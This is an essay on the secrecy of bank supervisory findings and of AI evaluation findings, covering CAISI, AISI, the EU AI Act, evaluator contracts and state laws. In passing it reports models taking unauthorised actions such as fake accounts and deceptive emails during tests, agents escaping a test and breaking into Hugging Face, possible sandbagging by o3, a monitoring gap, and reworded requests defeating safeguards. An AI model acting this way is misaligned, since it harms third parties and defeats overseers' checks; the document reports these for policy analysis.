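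The 2009 stress test does not show that examination reports could safely become public too. Prescott and Slivinski (2009), in *The Costs and Benefits of Bank Supervisory Disclosure*, point out that the test, unlike an examination, was meant to restore public confidence in the banks, which secret results could not do. The government was also ready to supply capital to any bank that failed the test and could not raise the money privately, but a bank with a bad examination report has no such offer.

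The timing of publication may also matter. Smith School of Business' *Stress Tests* describes an argument by the economist Pierre Chaigneau that regulators should withhold details about individual banks in good times and publish them in a crisis. In good times depositors assume that most banks are sound, so details could only start a run on the weaker ones. In a crisis they may suspect every bank, so details help the sound ones. But a regulator that suddenly started publishing would reveal that it thinks there is a crisis.

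### How publication could dry up the information

Economists have also explained why publishing findings might leave everyone knowing less. Prescott (2008), in *Should Bank Supervisors Disclose Information About Their Banks?*, notes that examiners depend on banks for much of what they know. If a bank tells examiners bad news, they will make it fix the problem. If they also publish what they learn, the bank has to face the market's reaction, which gives it another reason to withhold bad news.

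Suppose Example Bank's treasurer discovers a weakness that examiners have not noticed. These figures are invented:

- Fixing the weakness under supervision would cost $4 million.
- If she says nothing, there is a 25 per cent chance that examiners will find it anyway. The bank would then pay the $4 million and a $16 million penalty for hiding it.
- If the finding became public, higher borrowing costs and lost customers would cost another $10 million.

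The bank's expected cost, in millions of dollars, is then:

| | Findings stay secret | Findings become public |
|---|---|---|
| She tells the examiners | 4 | 4 + 10 = 14 |
| She says nothing | 25% × (4 + 16) = 5 | 25% × (4 + 16 + 10) = 7.5 |

The bank is better off telling examiners about this weakness if they keep their findings secret, but better off keeping quiet if they publish them. Under publication, the examiners and the public therefore learn about the weakness only a quarter of the time, whereas under secrecy the examiners would learn about it every time.

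The agency could restore her incentive to talk in two ways. It could raise its chance of finding the weakness from 25 to about 47 per cent, which would require many more examiners, or it could raise the penalty from $16 million to more than $42 million. In general, the penalty has to exceed (*s* + *m*)(1 − *p*)/*p*, where *s* is the cost of the fix, *m* is the market's reaction and *p* is the chance of discovery. When *p* is 25 per cent, every extra dollar of market reaction requires three more dollars of penalty.

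*Let the Light Shine on Bank Supervisors’ Examination Ratings* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2024) recommends the second solution. It objects that Prescott's analysis counts no benefits from publication, such as pressure from investors on badly run banks. If those benefits exist, it argues, the agencies should publish, and should punish dishonest bankers more heavily. That is reasonable when a bank has clearly lied, but less so in the treasurer's case, because her doubt about the forecast was private. It would be very hard to prove that she had it, let alone that she should have mentioned it.

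Prescott also argues that letting banks publish their own ratings would have the same result as making the agencies do it. Suppose ratings from 1 to 5 are equally common and investors treat every silent bank as average, a 3. Banks rated 1 and 2 will publish. Investors then know that the silent banks are 3s, 4s and 5s and treat them as 4s, so the 3s publish too. The 4s follow for the same reason, and only the 5s stay silent, so investors can infer their rating. If this is right, merely permitting publication would not keep a weak bank's rating secret, which is a good reason for the agencies to keep forbidding banks to advertise their ratings if they want the ratings kept secret.

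Other models provide weaker support for secrecy. Berlin (2015), in *Disclosure of Stress Test Results*, considers a regulator that keeps its findings secret but acts visibly, for example by making a bank raise capital. Secrecy then does not fully protect a bank that admits it is weak, because the market sees the regulator's response. To get honest answers, the regulator has to be lenient with some of the banks that admit weakness.

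How lenient the regulator must be depends on how well it can detect lies. Suppose it detects 60 per cent of weak banks that claim to be strong, and demands no extra capital from any bank it believes to be strong. A weak bank that lies then has a 40 per cent chance of avoiding the demand for extra capital. The regulator must give weak banks that admit they are weak at least the same chance, or they will lie too. Some weak banks therefore operate with too little capital, and lenders, who understand the policy, charge all banks more for uninsured debt.

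If the regulator caught 90 per cent of liars, it would need to let off only one confessing bank in ten. Berlin therefore finds that publication is more likely to be the better policy when the regulator's methods are inaccurate, because the regulator would then have to be too lenient to get banks to be honest. The result holds only if the regulator cannot impose very large punishments. It also implies that the regulators with the best case for secrecy are those that least need the banks' help, which is a little uncomfortable for the agencies.

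Publication could also change how hard the regulator works. According to Kleymenova and Tomy, Goldstein and Sapra argued in 2014 that publishing a regulator's actions disciplines it, because its reputation is at stake. But a regulator might also leave some of the monitoring to investors and collect less private information. The greater reliance on public signals after 1989 is consistent with that second possibility, but also with the simpler explanation that officials preferred to act on evidence they could defend in public.

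### Does candour depend on secrecy?

Economists have tested whether publishing findings causes runs, at least for formal orders. They do not seem to have directly tested the claim that banks would stop being frank with examiners, which courts and agencies have mostly treated as common sense. Berlin quotes a former FDIC vice chairman who told Congress in 1999 that banks need to know their information will stay in "the strictest confidence", but that is one official's opinion, and regulators have their own interest in secrecy. Prescott's model assumes that bankers weigh the disadvantages of talking and works out what would follow, but it cannot show how much real bankers hold back.

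The claim has two parts, one about examiners and one about banks. There is some indirect evidence for the part about examiners. If published orders became longer, became harder to read and used more standard wording after 1989, officials probably do write more defensively when they know outsiders will read their work. But lawyers draft orders with enforcement in mind, and publication might not change an examiner's comments on a cash forecast in the same way.

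The evidence for banks is thinner. Regulators relied more on public figures after 1989, as they would have had to if banks had told examiners less. The authors give more weight to another explanation, that regulators were concerned for their reputations, and the data cannot separate the two. Even a clear result would be about publishing orders, which reveal much less of what bank staff say than examination reports do.

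The claim is most plausible for information that bank staff volunteer, such as a treasurer's doubts, because examiners can read the bank's records anyway. A study that counted only the findings in final reports might therefore miss most of the harm.

The 2026 proposals could let researchers test whether banks' candour depends on secrecy. If the FDIC and the OCC let their banks show findings to merger partners and the Federal Reserve does not, researchers could compare the two groups before and after the change. The best measure would be the share of problems that banks report before examiners find them. If candour depends on secrecy, that share should fall at banks under the FDIC and the OCC relative to banks under the Federal Reserve, such as Example Bank.

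All three agencies would need to start recording that share now, in the same way, because nobody can reconstruct it later. The comparison would still be imperfect. The agencies also changed their rules on MRAs in 2026, at different times and in different words, which will affect what examiners write down. Showing a rating to two bidders under a confidentiality agreement is also a much milder step than publishing it. If banks became noticeably less frank even after this limited disclosure, the agencies would have their first real evidence for the claim. Otherwise, the case for publishing a short statement after each examination, as Denmark does, would be considerably stronger.

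## Who controls AI evaluation findings today

An AI evaluation finding is a conclusion, drawn from testing, about a model's capabilities, safeguards or behaviour. The companies that develop models test them, as do government bodies and private evaluators. No general law covers these findings in the way that the CSI rules cover bank examiners' findings. Example Bank may not reveal its examiners' conclusions, whereas an AI developer can usually reveal what testers concluded about its model, and often has a say in what the testers may publish.

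The table shows what would happen to a tester's finding that rewording a request gets round an unreleased model's safeguard against helping with cyberattacks. CAISI is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US Commerce Department unit that tests AI models, and AISI is the UK government's AI Security Institute. The NSA is the US National Security Agency, which gathers electronic intelligence.

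| Tester | Who holds the finding | Who may publish it | What decides | What the public gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | The developer | The developer | Its own choice, within state and EU law | A report on each major model, usually called a system card |
| CAISI | CAISI and normally the developer | CAISI until June 2026; the developer, as far as its agreement allows | Unpublished agreements and a White House instruction | No new CAISI reports since June 2026 |
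| US agencies under the June 2026 order | The agencies, and the developer if the NSA's director agrees | The agencies | An executive order and the rules on classified information | Apparently nothing so far |
| AISI | AISI and the developer | Both | Voluntary agreements and AISI's own policy | Selected results, some of them in system cards |
| EU's AI Office | The AI Office and the developer | The developer; the AI Office within limits | Article 78 of the AI Act and a code of practice | Summaries, when the code requires them |
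| Private evaluator | The evaluator and the developer | Depends on the contract | The contract | A report, often without confidential details |

### CAISI's agreements and the order to stop publishing

CAISI, which is part of the standards institute NIST, has no legal power to demand a model, so it tests American developers' unreleased models by agreement. Its predecessor signed memoranda of understanding (MOUs) with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2024, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. CAISI added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) quotes a spokesperson saying that the older partnerships continued under "updated MOUs".

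By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of still unreleased models. Developers often give it versions with reduced or no safeguards. Staff from other agencies may join the tests, some of which can take place in classified settings. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, which gives these details, mentions information-sharing but not who may publish the results. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that later that month the Commerce Department removed a section of its website about the newest agreements without explanation.

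Until June 2026, what the public learned from CAISI's evaluations depended partly on where a model came from. CAISI published its own evaluations of models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer. Its work on OpenAI and Anthropic models reached the public at least partly through those companies' blog posts, which described security improvements they had made as a result. NIST (2025) directed readers to the posts. The difference may be because CAISI can test DeepSeek's models without permission, since anyone can download them, but needs a company's cooperation to test an unreleased model.

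In June 2026 White House officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, told CAISI to stop publishing reports on its model reviews while the administration carried out a new executive order on AI. The Wall Street Journal first reported the instruction, and Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarises the Journal's story. The instruction came amid concern that models such as Anthropic's Mythos could help people carry out cyberattacks or make biological weapons. CAISI was expected to keep testing models and to share results inside the government.

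The pause has continued. The Associated Press reported on 8 November that the unit had stopped publishing its research and that officials had asked its staff to report informally to a White House office (ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, 2026). The unit is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Some critics fear that the White House could have the unit's findings altered or toned down to suit the industry.

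The White House stopped CAISI's reports with an instruction that became public only through a newspaper. It could do this because no statute sets out CAISI's duties or requires it to publish. The Federal Reserve, by contrast, changes its disclosure rule by publishing a draft and answering comments.

No published rule stops a developer from disclosing what CAISI found, although the developer's agreement with CAISI might. Developers' system cards are therefore a possible but incomplete source of CAISI's findings. Transformer noted in July that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable listed several vulnerabilities that AISI had found and none that CAISI had. The cards don't show whether CAISI found nothing worth listing or the companies left its findings out.

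### The secret testing framework

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. It asks developers to let officials try out "covered frontier models" for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive them. According to a law-firm summary on Mondaq, participation is voluntary and the order disclaims any licensing power, but refusing may be risky in practice.

The order also creates a classified process for measuring how capable models are at cyberattack and defence. The NSA's director decides when it is appropriate to share these assessments with developers and researchers, according to a Republican senator's letter asking the White House to let CAISI publish again (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). A developer could therefore submit a model and never learn how it did, whereas a bank gets its examiners' report. The NSA may have reason to be more guarded, since a detailed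 result could reveal what it tests for.

Officials finished the framework for these reviews around 1 August and briefed a few companies on 4 August. They said they would not publish it, and Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only participating companies would get the details. Semafor reported that companies that missed the briefing might not volunteer their models because they didn't know enough about the process.

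*Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) describes leaked details of a framework for closed models that have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks. A person familiar with the briefing said officials had not clearly defined either condition. During the review, the model would stay in a high-security environment that logs all access, and even the developer's staff would have limited use of it.

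The administration's defenders cited national security and said the document was still changing, according to The Daily Signal's *SCOOP* (2026). Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, told the outlet that there might be good reasons to classify the tests but "no good reason to hide how the program works". Bank regulators make roughly the same distinction. Example Bank's rating is secret, but anyone can read how the Federal Reserve defines a rating of 3 and what its examiners need before they can issue an MRA.

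In August, senators asked for a public framework and an unclassified reply within 30 days (Office of Senator Schiff, 2026). More than two dozen groups from the left and right made a similar request in September (Gold, 2026, *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*).

### Thirty records withheld

Protect Democracy, a non-profit, requested the framework under FOIA on 7 August and sued four agencies on 1 September. It also wanted to know which companies were taking part and what legal authority the government was relying on (Protect Democracy, *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release*, 2026). It argued in its complaint that the records would lose their value within weeks because new models were already going through the review (Protect Democracy, 2026).

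In September the two sides agreed on a narrower request. The government then refused to produce the key documents anyway, as The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported. Its letter of 30 October came with an index of 30 records, totalling 60 pages, all of which it withheld in full. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) lists them:

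- the framework itself, seven pages long and dated 31 July (Exemptions 1, 3 and 5);
- a draft executive order on AI security from 24 May, also seven pages long (Exemption 5);
- 28 emails and letters to AI companies, naming the "trusted partners" who may use a model before its release (Exemptions 1, 3 and 4).

Exemption 1 covers properly classified information, and Exemption 3 covers information that another statute protects. Exemption 4 covers trade secrets and confidential commercial information, and Exemption 5 covers internal government papers that would be privileged in a lawsuit.

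The government's case for withholding looks stronger for some records than for others. Exemption 5 is normally used to withhold records like a draft order that includes lawyers' discussion, and Exemption 4 to withhold records like the companies' customer lists, from which the government says it took the trusted partners' names. The framework is harder to withhold under Exemption 5, because the exemption's protection for deliberations generally ends when an agency adopts a final policy, and officials have shown this one to outsiders. Sam Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, who filed his own request, made the related point in The Daily Signal that the agencies do not have executive privilege.

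For Exemption 3, the government cites the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects details of cyber threats and defences that companies share with the government. A policy the government wrote itself doesn't obviously fall under that law. The remaining claim is Exemption 1, on which judges usually defer to the executive. The letter says disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security". Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on these claims by early November.

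None of the 30 records appears to be a test result, so the dispute is about the rules for testing and who gets early access. FOIA has no equivalent of Exemption 8 for AI evaluations. If a journalist requested the results themselves, an agency would have to fit each document it wanted to withhold into one of the general exemptions.

If CAISI made the finding about the cyberattack safeguard, Exemption 4 would protect technical details that the developer supplied. In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), the Supreme Court held that commercial information is confidential at least when its owner keeps it private and the government has promised to do the same. But the exemption covers only information "obtained from a person", and CAISI's own conclusion may not qualify. Exemption 5 might protect a draft but probably not a final report. CAISI might therefore have to release the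 conclusion with the technical details blacked out, unless the government had classified it.

If the NSA made the same finding, the journalist would have almost no chance of getting it. Under a 1959 statute, no law requires the NSA to disclose information about its activities, and courts accept this as a ground for withholding under Exemption 3. The foreseeable-harm test, which now limits Exemption 8, doesn't apply to Exemption 3. Moving tests from CAISI to the NSA therefore gives the findings stronger protection than a bank's examination report has, although Congress hasn't decided they need it.

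Classification would also limit what the developer may say. Employees with security clearances who disclosed a classified result could face up to ten years in prison under the espionage laws, whereas people who leak a CAMELS rating now mainly risk a fine or a ban from banking. However, the government can generally classify only information it owns, produces or controls. If the developer had found the same weakness in its own tests, its record of those tests should still belong to it, much as Example Bank may show a lender the business plan it also gave to examiners.

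### AISI and the American request to go first

AISI also tests by agreement and has no power to make developers provide a model. When it described its approach to evaluations in 2024, it said it would publish a selection of its results and leave out proprietary, sensitive or national security information. It keeps the details of its methods confidential so that developers can't prepare their models for the tests. Developers get fuller feedback than AISI publishes and can describe it in their system cards.

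AISI does publish findings that embarrass developers. In the summer of 2026 it reported that Anthropic's Mythos 5 had taken 17 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations during AISI's cybersecurity tests, and that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had taken two. Nolan reports that the models had created fake accounts and sent deceptive emails. The finding was also awkward for AISI, which had given the models internet access and switched off important safeguards.

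Requests under the UK's Freedom of Information Act would face exemptions for national security, commercial interests and information received in confidence. Officials must weigh the public interest in disclosure when applying the first two. As with FOIA in the United States, the confidentiality exemption applies more clearly to a developer's technical papers than to AISI's own conclusions.

AISI can publish findings only on models it has been able to test. In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give their newest models to AISI until US authorities had tested them, according to a Politico story described in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026). A senior US official told Politico that this had been the policy "with every new frontier model that comes out". Earlier that month Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to AISI,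 and Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reported fears in Britain that only the US government would review models in future. Since CAISI no longer publishes, a delay in AISI's testing can leave the public with no government findings on a model when it comes out.

### The EU's confidential reports

EU law gives regulators much stronger rights to information about models. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must evaluate them for "systemic risk", meaning the risk of large-scale harm. The European Commission's AI Office can demand documents or run its own tests on a model. Article 78 of the AI Act requires the Commission, national authorities and everyone else involved in applying the Act to respect the confidentiality of what they obtain.

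Article 78 uses secrecy to protect trade secrets and other intellectual property, effective inspections and audits, public and national security, and legal proceedings. It makes an exception where EU trade secrets law permits disclosure, such as to reveal wrongdoing in the public interest. Authorities may ask only for data that is strictly necessary and must delete it when they no longer need it. They may share confidential information with foreign regulators that have signed confidentiality arrangements.

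This is closer to the test in *Baumeister*, the EU ruling on supervisors' files, than to the Federal Reserve's rule, because it depends on the harm from disclosure as well as the source of the information. It also doesn't make the findings the Commission's property, or generally forbid a developer from discussing its own model. A journalist can ask the Commission for documents under the EU's public access regulation, but the Commission may refuse in order to protect commercial interests or an investigation, unless an overriding public interest favours disclosure.

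A voluntary code of practice describes how developers can show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Developers that sign its safety chapter give the AI Office a "model report" with the results of their risk assessment by the time they put a model on the EU market. They may redact the report only where national security law requires it, so a result that the NSA had classified could be missing. The public gets at most a summary, which signatories publish if it is necessary for assessing or reducing systemic risk. They may remove anything from the summary that would weaken safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information.

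The code also requires independent outside evaluators, unless the model is comparably safe to one already assessed or the developer can't find any after reasonable efforts. The evaluators must get adequate access and follow strict confidentiality protocols, as the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) summarises. Developers include their available reports in the model report, but the code lets the evaluators control publication of their own findings, which is more protection than many private evaluators elsewhere have.

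### Contracts with private evaluators

A private evaluator that wants to test an unreleased model or read internal documents has to sign a contract with the developer. The contract might let the developer read a draft and remove confidential details, or it might require the developer's approval before the evaluator publishes anything. Suppose the evaluator finds wording that defeats a model's cyberattack safeguard. A developer that can only remove details could cut the wording, but the evaluator could still publish that the safeguard fails. A developer with a right of approval could block both.

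Developers sometimes cut more from evaluation findings than the public would expect. After OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models, three outside researchers investigated for six days at OpenAI's offices. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) reports that the researchers were given seven questions agreed in advance, could not query the main model involved, and had to let OpenAI redact any non-public information.

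METR, a non-profit evaluator, accepted a milder version of this for its first Frontier Risk Report. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let it test internal models and see non-public evidence. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the companies could approve which non-public evidence appeared in the public report. In an earlier review, METR read an unredacted Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by its models and commented publicly on whether the redactions were appropriate, which gave readers an outside opinion on redactions they could not check themselves.

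In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" days later. But Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026), citing two people familiar with the talks, reports that both companies had privately sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. The companies worried mainly about "embedded" evaluators, who work inside a developer and might take its secrets to a competitor. The talks covered having company staff watch the evaluators and barring evaluators from working at two developers at once.

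*AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) summarises a Reuters report that Anthropic and OpenAI both wanted strict control until at least 5 October, though Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have moved on by 8 October. Anthropic told Reuters that evaluators it has worked with before choose their own methods and decide what to publish, while new firms need its approval for their reports until they know its models better. OpenAI said it normally cuts confidential details but does not seek to veto whole reports, and that evaluators may mention any large cuts.

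Removing secrets is harder to separate from controlling conclusions than these answers suggest. Another person told Reuters that what developers consider crucial intellectual property can overlap with what outsiders need to judge a model's risk, which leads to arguments and redactions. An evaluator explaining why the cyberattack safeguard fails may have to describe how the filter works. If the developer removes that passage, readers learn of the weakness but can't judge how serious it is.

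An evaluator that publishes its findings without the developer's permission can expect a lawsuit for breach of contract or misuse of trade secrets. It may worry more about losing access to the next model, because developers choose who evaluates their models. Example Bank, by contrast, can't replace an examiner who criticises its liquidity forecast.

Evaluators can avoid most of these clauses by testing only what customers can use, but that limits what they can find. Goyal and colleagues simulated three kinds of audit with different amounts of access, data and computing power. More data and computing power helped more than access to a model's internal workings when measuring whether the model treats two groups differently, but that access was decisive for catching a developer that reported false responses from its model. An outsider can therefore test for some kinds of unfairness without the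 developer's cooperation, but is likely to need it to check whether the developer is cheating.

### What state laws make developers publish

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and a report on each new frontier model. The report must summarise the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. The law doesn't require developers to publish the evaluators' own reports, so a developer can summarise a long, critical report in one sentence. However, the developer may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from its models.

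SB 53 lets developers redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe the nature of each redaction and the reason for it as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years. OpenAI's evaluators, by contrast, are allowed but not required to mention large cuts.

Other findings go only to the state. Large developers send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally, normally every three months. All frontier developers must report "critical safety incidents". SB 53 exempts these summaries and incident reports, along with employees' whistleblowing reports, from the state's public records law. This is the nearest American equivalent of Exemption 8 for AI findings, because it protects whole categories of document, whatever each one contains.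 The office may still pass the incident reports to the legislature, the governor or federal agencies, and from 2027 it must publish anonymised totals. The exemption doesn't stop a developer from publishing its own copy.

SB 53's duty to report incidents is narrow. Goyal and colleagues note that the Hugging Face break-in didn't trigger it, because the law focuses on death, injury and catastrophic risk from a model's behaviour outside an evaluation. The law also protects employees who work on these risks if they report a serious danger to the authorities, but outside evaluators, who are not employees, have to rely on more general whistleblower law.

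New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Like California's SB 53, it requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks, but it gives them 72 hours to report a serious incident to the state, compared with California's usual 15 days. A new office within the Department of Financial Services will oversee developers and issue annual reports. The department fined Goldman Sachs over CSI in 2015, and its bank examiners already have strict rules on disclosing findings.

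Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, also takes effect at the start of 2027. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, it is the first state law to require large developers to have annual independent audits, beginning in 2028. Those developers will then no longer be able to avoid an audit by refusing to sign a contract with an auditor, so these contracts will matter more.

### Bills in Congress

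No federal statute yet settles who may publish an AI evaluation finding. The bipartisan FRONTIER Act would put oversight of advanced models under a civilian-led federal framework. Representative Lori Trahan, one of its sponsors, told Nolan that oversight belongs in a civilian agency, "where it can be seen and questioned". This would move oversight away from the NSA, which has strong protection against FOIA requests, though a civilian agency could still classify its results.

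A narrower bill, the AI Security and Innovation Act, would write CAISI's existing role into law. A House committee considered it in June 2026. According to Transformer, a broader draft by Trahan and Jay Obernolte would have CAISI license private auditors and require developers to use one, though developers would not have to follow the auditor's recommendations. The two representatives had not introduced it by July.

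Anthropic has been circulating its own bill, which Politico published on 16 October. The bill would not require evaluators to have a licence, so the government could not use licence conditions to protect their right to publish. It would also override some state laws, though Anthropic has promised to rewrite that part because the wording was imprecise. If the final version displaced SB 53's publication duties without replacing them, developers could again choose how much to tell the public about catastrophic risk. Any bill now before Congress will have to start again if it does not pass by 3 January 2027, when the current Congress ends.

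## Whether AI evaluation findings should have the same status

Nobody seems to have proposed applying the full banking rule on secrecy to AI evaluation findings, though several people want governments to oversee AI developers in ways borrowed from finance. Wills makes the closest comparison in *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*. Under Wills's proposal, companies could train the largest models only if they submitted to government supervisors, who could read internal documents, question staff, observe meetings and, in serious cases, delay a release. Wills takes this combination of access and discretion from bank supervision. Wills warns that supervisors' files could attract hackers, but does not propose a rule on who owns a finding or who may disclose it.

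Other proposals borrow different parts of financial regulation. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) adapts the buffers, stress tests and coordinated responses that regulators built after the 2008 crisis. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, wants a testing body that the industry would pay for and the federal government would oversee. Claims Journal (2026) reports that he compared it to Finra, which polices American brokerage firms. These proposals mainly concern powers and institutions, so they leave open how much of financial regulation's secrecy AI oversight should adopt.

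### The main difference from a bank

Publishing a bank regulator's finding is dangerous mostly because its conclusion can start a run. If customers learn that a model can help someone make a weapon, they may cancel their subscriptions, which hurts the developer but doesn't make the model more dangerous. The danger in publishing an AI finding comes from its details, such as the wording that gets round a safeguard. A tester can usually remove those details and still publish the conclusion.

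The separation isn't perfect, because a published conclusion tells an attacker which model is worth trying. This matters most for models that anyone can download, since the developer can't withdraw them or repair their safeguards. Even so, government testers have published conclusions about dangerous capabilities. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) compares a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI with others on a test of whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. A success rate on that test does not give anybody a working attack. (CAISI released the assessment in July, so the pause in its publications that began in June had at least one exception.)

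Developers can also fix some problems much faster than banks. Example Bank might need six months to arrange more borrowing. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that METR found a bug in Anthropic's monitoring of AI agents, and that Anthropic took less than 24 hours to fix it. If secrecy is meant to give the company time to fix problems, it can often end sooner for AI developers than for banks.

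### Arguments for secrecy

Bank regulators say that secrecy keeps banks candid, and some AI researchers make a similar argument. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) suggests that developers are less averse to scrutiny and more open when reviewers agree to confidentiality. The argument is stronger for AI in one respect, because bank examiners can demand records, whereas CAISI and AISI test by agreement. A developer that dislikes the terms can refuse or hand over less.

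But testers learn most of what they need to know about a model's capabilities by running it. Staff candour matters more when evaluators examine a company's practices. Charnock, Williams and their co-authors point out that the people who run safety systems know things that nobody has written down. These people may also censor themselves, or move sensitive conversations elsewhere, when evaluators are present. An engineer's private doubt about a filter deserves the same protection as a bank treasurer's doubt about a cash forecast. The need for candour is therefore a good reason to keep interview notes confidential, but a weak reason for withholding test results.

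Governments can also require access by law instead of promising secrecy in exchange for it. The Future of Life Institute (2026) welcomed rules under which the European Commission could have the same access to a model as the developer's own employees. It cited METR's warning that its test of OpenAI's o3 model was "not robust to sandbagging by the model", meaning o3 could have underperformed on purpose without METR noticing.

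Secrecy is easiest to justify when details would help an attacker, and there seems to be little disagreement about withholding the most dangerous ones. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) notes that evaluators with deep access can learn how to bypass safeguards and where the filters are weak. The Next Web's *The rules for reviewing frontier AI models are secret* says the best argument for hiding the White House's review framework is that publishing it could show adversaries what officials check and what they don't. It replies that officials can describe the review process without publishing the tests. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank that criticises the secrecy, accepts that officials should withhold anything that could help someone carry out an AI-powered cyberattack.

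Some technical details are more dangerous to disclose than others. METR reported publicly that changing a single setting had removed an AI agent's activity from Anthropic's monitoring entirely. Only a person or AI agent already working inside Anthropic's systems could have used that flaw. Details of a flaw that any customer could exploit by typing a phrase into a chatbot need more protection.

Trade secrets are a separate concern. Goyal and colleagues note that even ordinary access to a model can let outsiders reverse-engineer some of its characteristics or use its answers to train a competing model. Anthropic has proposed a transparency rule under which developers could redact trade secrets, confidential business information and anything that would seriously compromise safety, but would have to identify and justify each redaction briefly. That should be enough protection for most findings.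 A competitor would learn almost nothing about how a model's safeguards work from the finding that they failed in 6 of 300 attempts. Customers may learn that the product is worse than they thought, but a company shouldn't be able to call that a trade secret.

The banking rule also stops a bank from using its rating as an advertisement. A developer whose model had a dangerous capability and good safeguards would be tempted to quote only the government's findings about the safeguards. Customers might also apply an old result to a new model. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) proposes limiting each finding to the version, uses and conditions that the evaluators examined. A rule could let the developer quote a finding only if it links to the tester's full public conclusion. This would deal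 with misleading advertisements better than banning disclosure does, because readers could check the quotation.

If developers were allowed to quote good results, those that stayed silent would come under pressure, as silent banks would. For AI, this pressure is mostly welcome because it would push developers to disclose bad results or fix the problem. But while testing is voluntary, a developer that expects a bad result might avoid the test.

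### Arguments against secrecy

If Example Bank fails because of a weakness that its examiners kept secret, deposit insurance protects its customers up to a limit. The public has no comparable insurance against an attack planned with an AI model, and most victims would probably have no dealings with the developer. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* that the people most affected by AI systems have little ability to scrutinise or contest what happens to them.

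One reply is that most people couldn't use the information. A depositor who learns of a liquidity problem can move money, but a person who learns that a model could help someone spread a disease can't do much about it. Organisations could do more than individuals. Companies that make DNA to order could screen orders more carefully, businesses could build on a different model, and legislators could decide that voluntary testing wasn't enough.

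AI findings also need checking in a way that bank ratings don't. A rating of 3 is a judgement, and nobody expects it to be reproduced independently. A claim that a model helps people make weapons is an experimental result, and it may be wrong. Testers can miss a capability because they had too little time or access to bring it out, or exaggerate one because they had too little context to interpret what they saw. Charnock and colleagues say in their January paper that outsiders need lasting access to the same version of a model to repeat a test. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposed format for reporting tests, includes a question about how evaluators deal with the "file-drawer" risk that bad results never appear and the published ones give too favourable a picture.

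Publication alone wouldn't solve this. Outsiders who read the results still couldn't run an unreleased model with its safeguards removed, and developers could train their next model on any published test questions. A second government team could repeat the most important tests confidentially. *Evaluation Cards* also mentions cryptographic commitments. On the day testers finish a report, they could publish a short code computed from its text. The code doesn't reveal the text, but any change to the text would produce a different code. When the report came out, readers could use the code to check that nobody had softened it.

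The banking rule could also stop a developer from warning its users. If the developer learned from CAISI that a safeguard was failing, it would have to ask a government lawyer for permission to tell the hospitals and laboratories using its model, and the Federal Reserve's version of that procedure has no deadline. The developer could run its own test and publish the results, as Example Bank can publish its own liquidity figures. But this would take time, and it wouldn't work if the government's test relied on classified knowledge of weapons. An exception for urgent warnings would help, though users would still have to wait while lawyers argued about what counted as urgent.

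The case for keeping bank findings secret also depends on powers that American AI testers don't have. If Example Bank ignores its liquidity MRA, the Federal Reserve can order it to act and fine it if it doesn't. The public can therefore have some confidence that examiners will deal with a secret finding, although they failed to do so in time at Silicon Valley Bank. CAISI can't order a developer to do anything. If a developer ignored a secret CAISI finding, customers and journalists couldn't press it to respond, because they wouldn't know about it.

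The government does have other ways to apply pressure, such as the export controls it used against Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models in June 2026. Testing may also become compulsory. Kalkar and colleagues report that the FRONTIER AI Act, now before Congress, would require large developers to be assessed every six months by an organisation licensed through the Commerce Department. A tester that could order a developer to fix problems would have a better claim to keep some findings private while the developer fixed them. California's SB 813, passed in September 2026, sets up official designation for independent verifiers but doesn't require any developer to hire one.

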